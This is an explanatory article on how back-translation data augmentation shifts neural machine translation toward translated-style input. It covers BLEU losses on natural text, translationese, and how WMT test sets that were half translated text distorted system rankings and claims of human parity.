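# How Data Augmentation Can Amplify Dataset Bias: Back-Translation and Other Cases

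## Data augmentation, back-translation and translated text

Data augmentation means adding modified or machine-generated examples to a machine-learning model's training data. Developers use it when real examples are scarce, expensive or unbalanced. For example, an image classifier may train on both original photographs and rotated copies, and a translation system may train on sentences produced by another translation system. The extra data usually improves average performance, but it can also increase an imbalance in the original data.

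Machine translation is a well-documented case. In *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) added 25 million partly machine-made sentence pairs to the training data of a German-to-English system, and its score on a standard 2018 test set rose by 4.6 points. The gain came from test sentences that had been translated into German, where the score rose by 10.4. On sentences first written in German, the kind users normally want translated, it fell by 1.0. These scores were computed automatically, but professional translators in Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back-Translation*, found that back-translated data improved the output on both kinds of input.

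### What augmentation is for, and what "amplification" means

Some augmentation keeps a model from depending on coincidental patterns in a small training set. A photograph of a cat rotated by ten degrees still shows a cat, and a classifier trained on both versions is less likely to rely on the angle. Other augmentation adds something the set lacks, such as pictures of a rare group or more text in one language. In both cases, the developer assumes that the labels stay correct and that the enlarged set still resembles the inputs the model will receive in use.

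"Bias" here means a systematic imbalance in the data or in a model's output, and "bias amplification" has two meanings. The first is that a model's output is more imbalanced than its training data. Suppose women make up 70% of the cooks in a set of labelled photographs, and a model trained on that set labels 80% of the cooks in similar new photographs as women. The second is that a model trained with augmentation is more biased than the same model trained without it. If augmentation lowered the figure for cooks from 80% to 75%, it would reduce the bias, but the model would still amplify the imbalance in its original data. Marie and colleagues compared models trained with and without the added data, so their result concerns amplification in the second sense.

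### Back-translation and forward translation

A translation model learns from parallel data, which consists of sentence pairs in two languages where people translated one side from the other. Parallel data is expensive, while monolingual data, text in one language with no translation, is cheap and plentiful. For *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) had 4.2 million parallel sentences in English and German, compared with 160 million monolingual sentences in German and 118 million in English.

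Older statistical systems had an obvious place for all that text, a separate component that estimated how plausible a sentence was in the target language. The neural systems of 2015 had no such slot. They were single networks that needed a source sentence for every target sentence. Sennrich and colleagues first tried a dummy source, a single placeholder word, which brought about half a point for a single English-to-German model. With too many such examples the network stopped using the source at all. Back-translation worked much better. For an English-to-French system it goes like this:

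1. Train a model in the reverse direction, French to English, on the parallel data.
2. Take a sentence from the French monolingual data, say *Cette prime n'est pas imposable*, and translate it with that model. The output might be "This bonus is not taxable."
3. Make a training pair with the machine-made English as the source and the French sentence, untouched, as the target. Do the same for millions of other French sentences.
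4. Train the English-to-French model on the real and the synthetic pairs together.

Sennrich and colleagues mixed real and synthetic sentence pairs without marking them. Later researchers often put a reserved token before each synthetic source sentence so that the model can distinguish it from real data, a practice called tagging.

The method is attractive because the machine's mistakes are in the input. Even if the English in step 2 is clumsy, the model is still trained to produce French that a French speaker wrote. Sennrich and colleagues tested how much the clumsiness matters by back-translating the same German text with systems of different quality. The back-translating systems differed by 6 points, but the final systems differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

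The gains were large for the time, at 2.8 to 3.7 points between English and German, depending on the direction and the test year. New text accounted for only part of the benefit. In a Turkish-to-English experiment with only 320,000 parallel pairs, back-translating the English side of those same pairs raised the score by 1.7 points on average. Back-translating new English raised it by 2.7. Fluency also improved. Sennrich and colleagues looked at the German words that their system assembled from fragments and that never occurred in the parallel data. About 75% of these were natural German without back-translation, and about 82% with it.

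Back-translation was designed to make up for a shortage of parallel data and to make the output more fluent, not to remove the traces of translation from the training data. It is therefore only a loose example of an augmentation that strengthens the bias its designers wanted to remove. Relieving the shortage also changed the balance between natural and translated input, but its designers were not trying to correct that balance.

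Forward translation, also called self-training, starts with natural text in the source language. The developer translates it into the target language with an existing model and trains a new model on the result. Because the new model learns to imitate the machine's output, translation errors should do more harm than in back-translation, as Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) point out in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*. For example, the baseline English-to-French model in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (Riley, Caswell and colleagues, 2019) translated "tax free" as *libre d'impôt*, a word-for-word version that French documents rarely use; the normal phrase is *pas imposable*. Forward translation with such a model would put *libre d'impôt* into the training set as the correct French.

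### Translationese

That literal phrase is an example of translationese, the features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. In *Found in Translation*, Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017) separate tendencies that researchers have proposed as common to all translation from those that depend on the source language. The general tendencies include simplification, where translators simplify complicated structures; explicitation, where they spell out what the source left implicit, for instance by adding a "therefore"; and standardization, where they keep too closely to the norms of the target language. The source-dependent tendency is called interference. For example, English "a silly thing happened" can become *en fånig sak hände* in Swedish, which copies the English noun phrase. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish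 Translation* (2026) gives *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened", as the idiomatic version.

Researchers mostly use "translationese" as a descriptive term, though it sounds like a complaint. Kunilovskaya (2026) says in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* that translationese is largely independent of quality, and that a text with no trace of it may be closer to an adaptation than a translation. Machine translation has its own form of translationese. It is less varied in structure than human translation and poorer in vocabulary and word forms than natural text, according to research reviewed in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026).

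Several of these features are easy to count. Riley and colleagues used three measures, for a source sentence $x$ and its translation $y$, with $|x|$ and $|y|$ their lengths:

$$\text{lexical variety} = \frac{\text{distinct words}}{\text{all words}}, \qquad \text{lexical density} = \frac{\text{content words}}{\text{all words}}, \qquad \text{length variety} = \frac{\big||x|-|y|\big|}{|x|}$$

Low values point to translationese. The length measure is based on the idea that a translator who follows the source structure closely will produce a sentence of similar length. Length also depends on which language the text was originally written in. In the news texts that Stymne (2017) used to tune her systems in *The Effect of Translationese on Tuning for Statistical Machine Translation*, there were 0.88 German words for every English word when the German was the original, and 1.03 when the German was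 translated from English. The ratios for French and Czech shifted in the same direction.

Classifiers can distinguish translated from original text largely by how often common short words appear. In *On the Features of Translationese*, Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015) trained classifiers on different sets of features. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* that lexical variety alone gave 72% accuracy and the frequencies of function words gave 96%. In Valentini and colleagues' own German classifier, frequent use of *auch* ("also") was the strongest single sign of original text, while *äußerst* ("extremely") was a sign of translation.

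The features of translationese do not always occur together. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models translate the same English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. The literal versions had more function words and pronouns, consistent with earlier studies of translated Chinese, but they also had longer sentences, whereas those studies had found shorter ones. Liu and colleagues treat translationese as a matter of degree, which seems right given how much it varies between two translations of the same passage.

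How reliably a classifier can detect translated text depends heavily on how much text it gets. Valentini and colleagues reached 99.4% to 99.95% accuracy in English, German, Spanish and Greek on stretches of about 2,000 words and punctuation marks from the European Parliament. On a cleaner collection, restricted to confirmed native speakers, accuracy was between 88.5% and 96.7%. *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification* (Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues, 2021) reports 85% to 94% for BERT, a neural language model, on paragraphs of about 80 words. On segments of about a sentence, Kunilovskaya's classifiers, which used only grammatical and other structural features, scored between 56 and 61 on a scale where guessing gives 50. Even translation experts do poorly at the task.

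Some of the high scores overstate how well classifiers detect translation. Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Translationese*, examined which words drove BERT's decisions on German text, half of it translated from Spanish. BERT scored 92%, against 73% for a classifier using hand-made features, but part of its success came from names of places and countries. Such names are false cues, or spurious correlations, which predict the label in the training data but not in general. Riley and colleagues had the same problem with single sentences. Their classifier scored 0.81 out of 1 when distinguishing natural French from machine translations of English news. When they replaced those translations with French sentences that a machine had translated into English and back, so that both classes had the same content, the score fell to 0.68. Part of that drop may have occurred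 because round-trip translation leaves different marks from human translation.

Changing the source language also lowers accuracy. In tests by Pylypenko and colleagues, a classifier trained on English translated from Spanish was right 91.9% of the time on other English translated from Spanish, but only 64.7% of the time on English translated from German. Natural and translated text do differ, then, but the difference is faint in any one sentence and varies with the source language. A translation model trains on millions of sentences, so even a faint regularity can affect what it learns.

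### Which kinds of sentence pair exist

Each side of a sentence pair can be natural or translated, which gives four combinations. Riley and colleagues described them for parallel data, and the table extends their scheme to synthetic data.

| Source side | Target side | Parallel data | Back-translation | Forward translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Translated | Yes (source-original) | No | Yes, with a machine-made target |
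| Translated | Natural | Yes (target-original) | Yes, with a machine-made source | No |
| Translated | Translated | Yes, if both sides come from a third language | Only if the monolingual text was itself a translation | Only if the monolingual text was itself a translation |
| Natural | Natural | No | No | No |

Papers also call source-original pairs "original", "direct" or "forward", and target-original pairs "reverse". The last row is empty because a person or a machine has to translate one side to make a pair. Yet users would presumably like that row's combination best, with natural text as input and output that reads as if a native speaker had written it.

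Parallel data normally contains both source-original and target-original pairs, but few collections record the proportions. Riley and colleagues used two classifiers to estimate them for one large English–French collection. One classified 47% of the French sides as natural, and the other 30%. Back-translation sharply lowers the share of pairs with a natural source side, because the source side of every pair it adds is machine-translated. Marie and colleagues added 25 million back-translated pairs to 5.2 million English–German parallel pairs. If half of the parallel pairs were source-original, the share of training pairs with a natural source side fell from 50% to about 9%.

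Jindřich Libovický described an oddity of back-translation in 2019 on the blog Machine Translation Weekly. Developers want a system that imitates human translators, who turn natural text into translationese, but back-translated pairs train the system to turn translationese into natural text.

### BLEU and COMET

Nearly all the early evidence on back-translation is in BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100. BLEU compares a system's output with a reference, a translation that counts as correct. It computes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. With $p_n$ for the share at length $n$, the score is

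$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and $e^{\,1-r/c}$ if the output has $c$ words and the reference has a larger number, $r$.

If the reference is "This bonus is not taxable" and the output is "This bonus is tax free", three of the five words match, as do two of the four word pairs, one of the three triples and neither of the two four-word sequences. Because no four-word sequence matches, the BLEU score for this sentence alone would be zero, although the two sentences mean the same thing. Evaluators avoid such zeros by adding up the counts over a whole test set. But BLEU still counts only exact matches, so the score depends on the wording of the reference, which is itself a translation whenever the source sentence is natural.

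COMET, by contrast, is a neural network that takes the source sentence, the output and usually a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give the translation. Its developers trained it on translations that people had rated. A paraphrase can score well on COMET even if it shares few words with the reference. Neither score is a good measure of translationese, however. Liu and colleagues built a separate measure of it and found only a low correlation with BLEU and with COMET.

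## Back-translation: gains on translated input, losses on natural input

Marie and colleagues measured the effect of back-translation separately for natural and translated input. They trained models in both directions between English and German, with 5.2 million parallel pairs, and between English and French, with 32.8 million. For each direction, they back-translated 25 million news sentences, added the resulting pairs to the parallel data without tags, and trained a new model from scratch with the same settings. They generated the synthetic sentences by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial translations at each step (12 here) and returns the most probable complete one.

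The test sentences came from the news test sets of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. These sets record each sentence's original language, so Marie and colleagues could compute separate BLEU scores for natural and translated input.

### The results in English, German and French

The score fell in all 32 tests on natural input, by 0.9 to 12.1 points, and rose in 21 of the 30 tests on translated input. The table averages the changes over the test years.

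| Direction | Natural input, average change | Natural input, largest loss | Translated input, average change from 2014 on | Translated input, largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −1.5 | −2.5 | +7.6 | +10.4 |
| English to German | −3.9 | −5.9 | +2.9 | +3.8 |
| French to English | −4.6 | −7.8 | +4.6 | +5.6 |
| English to French | −6.5 | −12.1 | +6.3 | +6.5 |

In a typical case, English to German in 2017, adding 25 million extra pairs lowered the score by 3.6 on natural input and raised it by 3.3 on translated input. The overall score changed by only 0.1, which hid both effects. The 2018 German-to-English result mentioned at the start is more misleading, because the overall score rose by 4.6 while the score on natural input fell by 1.0. The worst case was English to French in 2014, where the score dropped from 38.2 to 26.1 on natural input and rose from 33.5 to 39.6 on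 translated input.

In nine tests, back-translation lowered the score on translated input as well, and all nine date from 2013 or earlier. Marie and colleagues counted a sentence as translated whenever its original language was not the source language, and the older test sets include text from third languages. The reference for such a sentence is also a translation, so the pair does not resemble a back-translated pair, which has natural text on the target side. Bogoychev and Sennrich removed the third-language sentences from the French–English sets of 2008 to 2013, and in their experiments back-translation raised the score on translated input in every year. The later test sets therefore give a better estimate of the gain.

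*On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back-Translation* reports much the same pattern in BLEU scores, with far more synthetic data. On translated input, back-translation raised scores by 5.7 to 10.1 points in the four directions to and from English for German and Russian. On natural input, it lowered scores by 1.4 points from English to German, 1.7 from German to English and 2.6 from Russian to English, but raised them by 0.6 from English to Russian.

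### French, Estonian and Finnish into English

Bogoychev and Sennrich compared back-translation with forward translation. For French, they had 35.8 million parallel pairs and added either 49.8 million back-translated or 46.1 million forward-translated sentences. For Finnish, they had 3.1 million pairs and added 14.5 million sentences by either method. For Estonian, they had 0.9 million pairs and added 2.9 million sentences. They made every synthetic set twice, once with a transformer, like their final models, and once with a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older design. They also used sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of beam search.

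The table shows the average change in BLEU against a model trained on the parallel data alone.

| Language, and system that made the synthetic data | Back-translation, natural input | Back-translation, translated input | Forward translation, natural input | Forward translation, translated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, transformer | −2.3 | +4.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| French, RNN | −1.2 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
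| Finnish, transformer | −1.5 | +6.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Finnish, RNN | −2.2 | +5.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| Estonian, transformer | +2.5 | +8.3 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Estonian, RNN | −1.2 | +2.6 | −1.9 | −2.3 |

The Finnish rows leave out 2018 because the published table appears to contain a mistake for that year. Without synthetic data, the score for the whole test set is 18.3, which is lower than the scores for both of its parts (19.4 and 22.1).

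In French, back-translation lowered the natural-input score in all six test years, whichever system made the data. Forward translation by the RNN did the opposite, raising the natural-input score in every year except 2010 and lowering the translated-input score in every year. The transformer's forward translations brought no gain on average, and the transformer was about a point worse than the RNN at translating French into English.

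*On the Language Coverage Bias for Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2021) also reports gains from forward translation on natural input. The gains were 1.9 points for English to Chinese, 1.0 for English to Japanese and 0.5 for English to German.

Estonian is the main exception. Back-translations from the transformer raised the score on natural Estonian by more than forward translations did. This gain depended heavily on the quality of the synthetic data. The English-to-Estonian transformer scored 18 BLEU and the RNN only 12, and back-translations from the RNN lowered the score on natural input. Forward translation was even more sensitive to quality. In both Finnish and Estonian, forward translations from the weaker system lowered the score on both natural and translated input.

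### How much natural source text remains

One possible explanation for the losses is dilution, since back-translation shrinks the share of training pairs with a natural source side. If there are $P$ parallel pairs, of which a fraction $f$ is source-original, and $S$ synthetic pairs, the share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{fP}{P+S}$$

When $f$ is one half, this gives the 9% mentioned earlier for Marie and colleagues' English–German experiments, and about 28% for English–French (16.4 million of 57.8 million pairs).

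The one-half figure is only an assumption. Riley and colleagues' two classifiers labelled 22% and 29% of the German sides of English–German training data as natural. If those estimates are right, natural German made up 4% to 5% of the sources in the German-to-English experiment, and natural English made up at most 12% to 13% in the opposite direction. The classifiers' estimates for French were 30% and 47%, which would put natural French at 17% to 27% of the sources for French to English, and natural English at up to 30% to 40% for English to French. These figures are rough, since one of the German classifiers scored only 0.65 out of 1 on sentences of known origin.

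Dilution predicts the wrong ranking of losses with either set of figures. English–French kept much more natural source text than English–German but had larger losses. With the classifier estimates, the predicted order is exactly reversed: German to English had the smallest share of natural sources and the smallest loss, and English to French had the largest of both. Marie and colleagues suggest that their models overfit the back-translations because these far outnumbered the parallel pairs, but in English–French there were fewer back-translations than parallel pairs.

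Within a language pair, adding more synthetic data usually increases the loss on natural input. Marie and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 million back-translated sentences, or 76.6 million for English to French. The average loss on natural input grew from 1.5 to 2.8 points for German to English, from 4.6 to 6.9 for French to English, and from 6.5 to 10.9 for English to French, where the 2014 score was now down by 17.6. For English to German, the loss stayed at 3.9, although the share of natural sources had dropped from 9% to under 2%.

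Wang and colleagues held the proportions constant by adding as many back-translated pairs as there were real ones. If half the real pairs were source-original, then source-original pairs made up 25% of the combined data in each experiment. On natural input, the German-to-English score fell from 41.4 to 38.1, while the Chinese-to-English score rose by 0.5 and the Japanese-to-English score by 0.3.

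The share of natural sources a model trains on can also differ from the share in the dataset, because developers can repeat some examples more often than others. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018) added 226 million synthetic pairs to 5.2 million real ones, which by the formula leaves about 1% natural sources. But it trained on each real pair 16 times as often as each synthetic one, which raises the share to about 13%.

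### The strength of the starting model

Marie and colleagues' low-resource experiments are the best evidence that the share of natural sources does not determine whether back-translation helps or hurts. They trained models on only 200,000 pairs drawn at random from the parallel data, then used these weak models to back-translate one million sentences. The share of natural sources was about 8%, nearly the same as in the large English–German experiments, but the score rose in every test, by 0.7 to 12.4 points on natural input and by 2.1 to 21.1 on translated input.

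The next table gives the average scores on natural input before back-translation, and the changes after it.

| Direction | 200,000 pairs: starting score | 200,000 pairs: change | All pairs: starting score | All pairs: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.0 | +9.7 | 31.2 | −1.5 |
| English to German | 18.5 | +3.5 | 31.3 | −3.9 |
| English to French | 21.7 | +5.6 | 32.3 | −6.5 |
| French to English | 27.6 | +3.2 | 37.8 | −4.6 |

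If back-translation helps a model by adding target-language text and hurts it by training it on the wrong kind of input, it should help more than it hurts when the starting model is weak. A model that has seen only 200,000 German sentences has not learned to write German well, so a million more help it a great deal, whatever their source sentences look like, and more than they would help a model that has already seen five million.

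Other experiments mostly fit this pattern. Bogoychev and Sennrich's starting model for Estonian scored 18 to 19 BLEU on natural input and gained from good back-translations. Their Finnish model scored 23 to 24 and lost a little, and their French model scored 29 to 47 and lost somewhat more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the language pairs that started at 20.9 and 28.4 gained, and the one that started at 41.4 lost. BLEU scores from different languages and test sets are not strictly comparable, so this ordering is only suggestive, and the comparison within each row of the table is safer.

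For two low-resource language pairs, the origin of the parallel data is known, so no assumption about $f$ is needed. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation*, had 40,000 sentence pairs first written in Nepali and 7,500 first written in English. For Nepali to English, adding back-translated English social-media posts cut the share of natural Nepali sources from 84% to under 5%, yet the score on natural Nepali rose from 20.4 to 22.3. For English to Burmese, with about 18,000 pairs all first written in English, the score rose from 28.1 to 30.0. Back-translation may not account for all of these gains, because Shen and colleagues also tagged each example with its origin, gave real pairs more weight, and used a network more than four times as large for the augmented models.

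A weak starting model usually comes with a weak back-translator, since both learn from the same few pairs, so the low-resource experiments cannot separate their effects. Marie and colleagues think the back-translator's quality has an effect of its own, because very poor back-translations may not resemble human translations closely enough for the model to confuse the two. Bogoychev and Sennrich's French results are consistent with this. Their RNN was 3 points worse than the transformer at back-translating, and its output hurt performance on natural input about half as much. But in Estonian and Finnish, the worse back-translator led to the worse result.

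Having less to gain also does not explain how far the large English-to-French model fell. After back-translation, it averaged 25.8 on natural English, while the low-resource model averaged 27.2. The low-resource model scored higher in four of the seven test years, even though it was trained on 1.2 million pairs, most of them poor, and the large model was trained on 57.8 million. Something in the added data must have harmed the large model.

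### Beam search and sampling

Beam search may be part of the reason. Three groups have tested English-to-French models on the full 2014 news set, which includes both natural and translated input. If half the parallel data was source-original, roughly a quarter of the training sources were natural in all three cases.

- Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, added 39 million pairs made by beam search to 41 million real ones, and the score dropped from 40.6 to 32.6.
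- Marie and colleagues, also with beam search, went from 36.0 to 32.9.
- In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov and colleagues added 31 million pairs made by sampling to 35.7 million real ones, and the score rose from 41.0 to 43.8.

The studies also differed in ways other than the method of generation. Edunov and colleagues used larger models than Marie and colleagues, and Caswell and colleagues caution that they ran each French experiment only once, without tuning. The French-to-English results allow a closer comparison, but only on natural input. Over the test years 2008 to 2012, Marie and colleagues' system lost 4.9 points on average with beam search. Bogoychev and Sennrich's system lost 2.4 with sampling, although they added twice as many synthetic pairs.

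Beam search always selects for the most likely wording, so its output is very regular. Edunov and colleagues found that their English-to-German model learned such data almost immediately. After five passes, its average uncertainty about the next word was lower than for a choice between two equally likely words. Adding 24 million pairs made by beam search raised the average score by 0.8 points, while adding pairs made by sampling raised it by 2.5. With only 80,000 real pairs, beam search worked better than sampling, which is consistent with the gains in Marie and colleagues' low-resource experiments.

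Sampling does not remove the problem, though. Bogoychev and Sennrich still lost points on natural French in every test year.

### BLEU on natural input

These results are all BLEU scores, and researchers dispute whether BLEU measures translation quality fairly on natural input. The reference for a natural sentence is a translation, so a model that has learned from back-translated data to write more like a native author may score lower simply because its wording differs from the translator's.

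The choice of reference can determine whether back-translation raises or lowers the score. In *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues scored the same English-to-German output against two sets of human references. On natural input, back-translation lowered the score by 1.4 points with the references they had commissioned and raised it by 1.2 with the original WMT references. This 2.6-point difference is larger than any of the German-to-English losses in Marie and colleagues' main experiment, so those losses could come from the wording of the references. The 12-point drop in English to French is much harder to explain that way. Marie and colleagues used only BLEU to measure quality. In studies that used human raters, the raters often preferred the output of systems trained with back-translation.

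## Test sets that were half translated text

WMT's organisers published one score per system for each whole test set, and from 2014 to 2018 about half the source sentences in those sets were translations. In 2018, for example, they translated about 1,500 English newspaper sentences into German and about 1,500 German sentences into English, according to *Findings of the 2018 conference on machine translation WMT18* (2018). They used the same 3,000 pairs to test systems in both directions, which halved the cost.

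When a sentence pair was originally written in English, English-to-German systems received natural input and German-to-English systems received translated input. A gain on one half of the test set could therefore cancel a loss on the other, as happened with Marie and colleagues' English-to-German model on the 2017 set. The language labels let anyone separate the halves, as Marie and colleagues later did.

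### How the mix can decide a ranking

Two English-to-German systems from the 2018 competition had very different BLEU scores on the two halves. Facebook-FAIR relied on large-scale back-translation.

| System | Natural input | Translated input | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Marian | 52.5 | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| Facebook-FAIR | 45.8 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Microsoft-Marian led by 6.7 points on natural input and trailed by 4.5 on translated input. If natural input has weight $w$ in the overall score, and that score is a weighted mean of the two halves, the systems tie when

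$$41.6 + 10.9\,w = 46.1 - 0.3\,w, \qquad w = \frac{4.5}{11.2} \approx 0.40$$

Microsoft-Marian beats Facebook-FAIR by about one BLEU point when natural and translated input are weighted equally, although human judges ranked Facebook-FAIR first that year. Facebook-FAIR would have won on BLEU if natural input had been given a weight below about 40%.

BLEU adds up the matching word sequences across all sentences before computing the score, so longer sentences count for more and the score for a whole set is not exactly the mean of the scores for its halves. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, found that sentences from English newspapers were generally longer than those from German ones, in both their English and German versions. The English-to-German score therefore probably gave natural input somewhat more than half the weight, which helped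 Microsoft-Marian. In the German-to-English test, the same sentences gave extra weight to translated input.

Facebook-FAIR's scores were also unusual for this language pair. Of the 63 English-to-German systems from 2015 to 2018 that Graham and colleagues examined, only one, presumably Facebook-FAIR, had a higher BLEU score on translated input than on natural input. But other systems also changed order between the two halves in 2018. The rank correlation was 0.58, which for 16 systems means that 25 of the 120 pairs were in the opposite order.

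### The claim of human parity

The mixed test sets first drew wide criticism over a comparison of machine and human translation. In 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity on news, meaning that human ratings showed no statistically significant difference between its output and human translations. The team had tested the system on the 2017 WMT set of 2,001 sentences. Half of them were first written in English, so the system was translating their Chinese versions back into English.

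In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) suspected that these sentences were easier because translators tend to simplify. Consistent with this, lexical variety was 13% higher in the natural Chinese half, based on samples of about 22,000 words from each half.

They then asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers to rank three English versions of each sentence: a human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's. The evaluators went through whole documents in order and could see the neighbouring sentences. On 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's output. On 204 sentences that had been translated into Chinese, Microsoft's output ranked slightly higher, but not significantly.

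Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found a similar pattern. On natural Chinese, the human translations led by about 5 points out of 100. That lead disappeared on translated Chinese because Microsoft's score was more than 6 points higher and Google's more than 10, while the score for human translations barely changed.

The result also depended on who judged the translations. On text originally written in Chinese, the professional translators saw a much larger gap between the human and Microsoft versions than the bilingual researchers did, and the researchers' rankings alone showed no significant difference. Even the professionals agreed with each other only modestly, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

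Graham and colleagues also found that the original evaluation's sample was too small. Microsoft had collected about 1,600 usable ratings per system, but these covered only 181 distinct sentences. The best human translation averaged 67.1 on the 92 natural sentences, compared with 64.8 for the best machine output, but the machine led by 73.8 to 70.3 on the 89 translated ones.

If parity means the absence of a significant difference, a small sample makes it easier to claim because the test has less statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. Graham and colleagues calculate that if one system's translations would get the higher rating 53% of the time, a test on WMT's usual 1,500 sentences per system would detect the difference more than 80% of the time. For 92 sentences, the standard approximation for the same test gives only about 11%.

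The same objection applies to the 204 translated sentences in Toral and colleagues' study, which came from only eight documents. The study found no significant difference on those sentences, but that is weak evidence that the machine and the human translators were equally good. The human translators did significantly better on natural Chinese, which is stronger evidence against parity because low power cannot explain a difference that the test detected.

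### Higher human scores on translated input

The pattern in the Chinese-to-English set also appeared in other translation directions. In *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, Zhang and Toral (2019) took the human scores for 17 directions in the 2016 to 2018 WMT competitions and separated them by whether the input was natural or translated. WMT's raters had scored each output from 0 to 100 for how well it expressed the meaning of the reference. In all 34 combinations of direction and year, the best system scored lower on natural input than on the whole set. It scored higher on translated input than on the whole set in every combination except Russian to English in 2018, where the two scores were the same.

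The difference in scores between the two halves was largest where the systems were weakest. For English to Turkish in 2017, the best system scored 53.4 on the whole set, but 40.0 on natural English and 65.2 on translated English. For Russian to English in 2018, the best system scored 81.0, and scores on the two halves differed by only 0.1.

Graham and colleagues found the same tendency across all the systems in the 2017 and 2018 competitions, not only the best ones. On average, systems scored higher on translated input in all 16 directions compared, with gaps ranging from 1.7 points (Russian to English) to 18.0 (English to Latvian). Differences between raters are unlikely to explain this, because WMT gave each rater nearly equal proportions of sentences from both halves. But the two halves contained different news stories, so translation may not account for the whole gap.

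BLEU scores showed no such consistent pattern. On average, German-to-English systems scored 10.0 points higher on translated input, while English-to-German systems scored 6.3 points lower. In both directions, scores were higher on sentences originally written in English. For this language pair, the difference in a system's BLEU scores between the two halves of the test set depended more on which sentences they contained than on whether the input was natural. Marie and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two models on the same sentences.

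Easier input doesn't change the ranking of systems if it helps them all equally. Judging by the human scores, it usually helped them about equally. In 24 of the 28 competitions in 2017 and 2018, the correlation between systems' human scores on the two halves of the test set was above 0.93. For BLEU, it was above 0.93 in only 16. Turkish to English in 2018 had the lowest correlation by either measure, at 0.70 for human scores and 0.11 for BLEU, but only six systems took part.

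Some systems did change rank considerably between the two halves. Among the Chinese-to-English systems that Zhang and Toral examined, the 2018 system that came ninth on natural input came first on translated input. That change means little, because WMT's significance test found no significant differences among the top ten on either half. In 2017, though, the system that came first on natural input came fourth on translated input, outside the group statistically tied for first.

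Mixed test sets therefore made machine translation look better than it was on the input users normally have, which distorted comparisons with human translators. They also favoured systems that were especially good at translated input, which back-translation tends to produce. The rankings from human evaluation were still fairly reliable, but the BLEU rankings were less so.

### Natural source text from 2019 onwards

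In 2019, WMT's organisers changed the test sets so that all except French–German and German–Czech had only natural text on the source side. Graham and colleagues recommended the same change for machine-translation tests in general, although Jingwei Ni and colleagues later argued for reporting results on both natural and translated input.

The reform made it harder for gains on translated input to hide losses on natural input. But it also made every reference a translation, whereas half the references in the mixed sets had been natural text. BLEU's bias toward output that resembles a translator's wording therefore affected the whole set.

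Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that WMT still used only source texts originally written in the source language, to avoid translationese. Of the 36 teams that took part, 16 reported using synthetic data, such as back-translations, even though nearly all now built their systems on large language models.

By then the organisers were worried instead that the tests were too easy. On the 2024 English-to-Spanish set, the best systems made hardly any errors, according to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025). For the 2025 news, social-media and speech tests, the organisers used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, and kept the documents it rated hardest. They also chose English opinion pieces over plain news reports, because opinion pieces tend to have a more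 complex style.

Human evaluation determined the official ranking. For most of the 15 language pairs with human evaluation, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, a procedure called error span annotation (ESA). Automatic scores only helped select which systems the annotators would evaluate. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but the annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems. The human translations were also an imperfect standard, finishing in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs.

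The organisers gave automatic scores an even smaller role in 2026. WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every main submission, apart from obviously broken systems, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Its annotators saw several translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had tested this format on English-to-Japanese translations in *Contrastive ESA*. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds, and annotators' scores differed less from one another.

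Many of the language pairs in 2026 had no human reference. For ten of them, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built substitutes by generating translations with seven models and choosing among them using automatic quality scores. They did the same for six pairs that had some form of human reference. At first, the scores sometimes favoured fluent text in the wrong language, such as Russian instead of Kazakh. They corrected this with a penalty for the wrong language, but in the later human evaluation some of their references still scored as much as 17 points below the strongest competing systems. A system may therefore score poorly against such a reference because its translation is better.

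## Where human raters disagree with the automatic scores

The BLEU losses on natural input may not mean that quality fell, because the references are translations and may favour output that reads like a translation. For instance, translators often keep the source's word order, so a system that does the same will share more word sequences with the reference.

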